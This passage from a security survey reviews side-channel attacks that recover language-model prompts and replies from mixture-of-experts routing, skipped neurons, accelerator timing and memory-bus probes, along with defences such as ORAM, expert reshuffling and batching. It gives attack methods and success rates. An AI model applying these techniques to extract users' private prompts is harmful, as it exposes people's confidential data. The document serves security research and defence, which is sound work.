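For prompts, the attacker trained a classifier to recognise private details from the number of tokens per expert. When the prompts were short health records in a known template, the classifier identified the right illness out of 116 in 99.8% of cases on both devices. For replies, the attacker recovered 92.8% of the tokens on the CPU and 82.5% on the GPU. Many of the wrong tokens were close in meaning to the right ones, such as "home" for "house".

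The 99.8% figure depends heavily on the template. When the prompts were free text, accuracy fell to 56.5% for short prompts and 68.8% for long ones, even though the attacker had exact counts recorded by the model's own software. Guessing would give 0.9%. In the same test on TinyMixtral, a small model with four experts in each of 12 layers, accuracy was below 10%. TinyMixtral provides only 48 counts, compared with 1,664 for DeepSeek-V2 Lite, and its experts are less specialised.

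Reply recovery also depends on training text similar to the replies. Again using exact records, an attacker recovered 93.6% of the tokens in general answers after training on general text, but 67.8% after training on medical answers. Other users' workloads add noise. With three running, the share of experts identified correctly fell to 81.4% on the CPU and 68.3% on the GPU.

Nuriyev and Kulp studied only the second half of such an attack. They recorded exact expert choices from gpt-oss-20b and trained a transformer on 100 million tokens of web text to reconstruct the words. It recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages. A simpler network that processed each token separately recovered 63.1%, and much of the transformer's gain over it came from context. The 91.2% is slightly lower than MoEcho's figure for general text, but web text is more varied and includes unpredictable strings such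 as passwords.

Grammar partly explains why the experts a model uses are so closely tied to the words it processes. According to *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, routers tend to group tokens by part of speech and word form, although nobody trains them to do so.

### Neurons that the model skips

Some systems skip individual neurons, the units of a feed-forward step. If a neuron's output is zero, its weights in the next calculation have no effect, so the system need not read them. This resembles the zero pruning that exposed image classifiers in 2018, except that here the input affects reads as well as writes.

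Jo and colleagues exploited this on a CPU. They attacked a model running in a confidential virtual machine, which Intel's TDX technology encrypts and isolates from the host machine's operator. The operator still manages the memory in pages of 4,096 bytes and can find out which pages the virtual machine uses. In Llama-2-7b, one neuron's weights fill two pages, so page-level information is enough to tell whether the model used that neuron.

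The attacker monitored only 100 neurons in the first layer. To find each token, the attacker ran a copy of the model, checked the possible next tokens from most to least probable, and chose the first one that would activate the same neurons. The recovered prompts and replies scored above 0.95 on BLEU, a measure of text overlap where 1 is a perfect match. Monitoring slowed the victim by 3.7% to 7.2%.

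The attack requires a copy of the model's weights, but monitoring 400 neurons was enough when the owner had adapted a public model with a small private add-on. Jo and colleagues also assumed that the victim had blocked the leak from the embedding table, so protecting that table alone would not keep the text private.

### Evidence from accelerators

Most of these results come from CPUs:

| Work | Hardware | Evidence |
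|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | CPU | Embedding lookups |
| *Detokenization Leaks* | CPU | Accesses while converting tokens to text |
| Ding and colleagues | CPU and GPU | Expert counts and choices |
| Jo and colleagues | CPU | Reads of individual neurons' weights |
| Nuriyev and Kulp | None, since the model's software recorded the choices | Expert choices |

Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues (*GATEBLEED*, 2025) attacked an actual accelerator, the matrix unit that Intel builds into some server CPUs. The unit powers down when idle and takes up to 20,000 extra clock cycles to respond when it wakes. By timing this delay, they identified the chosen expert every time in their test. The method requires that the experts differ in size or that the number of experts used varies between tokens. It doesn't use memory accesses, so hiding addresses would not prevent it.

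The GPU part of MoEcho is therefore the closest of these results to a memory-access attack on an accelerator, but it requires the attacker to run software on the same GPU. In 2025, Mohammadi and colleagues still listed threats to transformers among the open research questions.

If an accelerator keeps a mixture-of-experts model in external DRAM, a bus observer should find it easier to identify which experts are used than to recover a network's structure. The structure attacks relied on exact volumes, so they needed nearly every access. An expert can be identified from the address of any one of its weights, and each expert in DeepSeek-V2 Lite has 8.65 million weights. A probe that sees only part of the traffic could therefore be enough.

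### What data-centre protection covers

Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode that works with a confidential virtual machine on the CPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes it as protecting the weights, prompts, key-value cache and generated tokens on the CPU, in GPU memory and on the links between the chips. These guarantees cover the contents of the data but do not cover the size or timing of a transfer, or which chips it passes between.

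These GPUs have stacked memory inside the chip package, where a bus probe can't reach it. This probably protects the access pattern better than the encryption does, at least while the whole model fits in that memory. If the owner keeps some experts in the CPU's memory to save space, those experts' addresses appear on an ordinary memory bus. At two bytes per weight, loading one expert of DeepSeek-V2 Lite moves about 17 MB, which would be easy to notice. But all its experts are the same size, so an attacker could not tell from the volume alone which one the GPU loaded.

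Large services may also spread the experts over many GPUs. Nuriyev and Kulp point out that an attacker might then need to know only which GPU is busy, and stacked memory does not hide that.

The MoEcho attacks on GPUs are less of a threat if each customer has a GPU to itself. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's system, notes that attacks on the GPU itself usually assume that the attacker and victim share direct access to it.

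### Physical observation of memory in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, researchers demonstrated several attacks on the memory buses of confidential-computing servers. Intel (2025) lists WireTap and Battering RAM, which affected its third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail, which extended WireTap to DDR5 memory and newer Xeons. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system, cites TEE.fail and Battering RAM as 2026 papers at a leading security conference.

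TEE.fail had the most serious consequences for AI services. Chuang and colleagues extracted keys including those for attestation, the process by which a server proves to a customer that its protections are on. The Hacker News (2025) reported that an attacker with the stolen keys can run AI workloads without any protection while claiming to use Nvidia's confidential mode. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that the attack also bypassed an AMD feature meant to hide encrypted data.

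An attacker who can do this does not need to reconstruct prompts from access patterns, because the customer would send the prompts to a machine where the attacker can read them directly. The keys came from the CPU's memory, so the GPU's stacked memory did not prevent the attack.

Better encryption could protect the keys, but someone with a probe on the bus could still see the addresses. The embedding table of a model running on such a CPU would be easy to target. If the processor spread each row evenly over eight memory channels, every channel would carry 16 of the row's 128 bursts, so someone probing one channel would see part of every lookup.

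### Which defences still work

Defences that disguise a network's structure, such as false layer boundaries and extra channels, do not help if the model is public. Encryption still leaves the choice of expert or row visible. GuardNN guarantees an access pattern that does not depend on the input, but this guarantee excludes networks that skip work according to the input, so it would not cover expert routing.

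A secret but fixed rearrangement of addresses helps little. Each token or expert would get a new address and keep it, as in a simple substitution cipher, so the addresses for common words would still be accessed often. The attack in *Detokenization Leaks* works on arbitrary symbols of this kind. Nuriyev and Kulp suggest changing the experts' identities periodically, which should work better the more often the owner does it.

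Constant-shape traffic also doesn't hide addresses, so an observer who sees them could still identify the experts. If all experts are the same size, a model that chooses two per layer already reads the same volume for every token. Sending that volume at a steady rate would hide the timing from a co-tenant.

Oblivious RAM hides the addresses, and its overhead is much more acceptable for an embedding table than for a whole network. For a table of 32,000 rows of 8 KiB each, one lookup with the Path ORAM design described earlier would move 128 rows, or 1 MiB. Llama-2-7b reads about 14 GB of weights to generate a token, so the lookup would add less than 0.01% to the traffic. Reading the whole table every time would be simpler but add about 2%. For a long prompt, it might even move less data than ORAM, because one pass through the table could serve all the tokens.

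*LAORAM* (2021) adapts ORAM to the embedding tables of recommendation systems, where an address can reveal a user's political views or taste in films. These tables can take up terabytes, so reading a whole table for each lookup is impractical. Jo and colleagues mention the option of calculating the embeddings instead of looking them up.

ORAM is a poor fit for experts because they are few and large. For a layer with 64 experts, Path ORAM would need a tree with seven levels, and each access would move 56 experts' worth of data. Fetching six experts would move 336 experts' worth, compared with 64 if the accelerator read them all. But reading them all would still move almost 11 times as much expert data as reading only the six chosen, which would remove much of the reason for using this kind of model. The same is true of skipping neurons, since the only complete way to hide which ones a model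 uses is to read them all.

Random noise is harder to average out when it protects a prompt than when it protects a network's structure, because a user may send a private prompt only once. But each token leaves evidence in many layers, and the attacker can use neighbouring tokens as context. When Nuriyev and Kulp replaced some of the observed expert choices with random ones, reconstruction became less accurate but still worked.

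Batching may add the least overhead of any way to hide which experts a user's tokens activate, because a busy service already batches requests for speed. A confidential virtual machine for a single user, as in Jo and colleagues' experiment, lacks this protection because its batches contain no other users' tokens.
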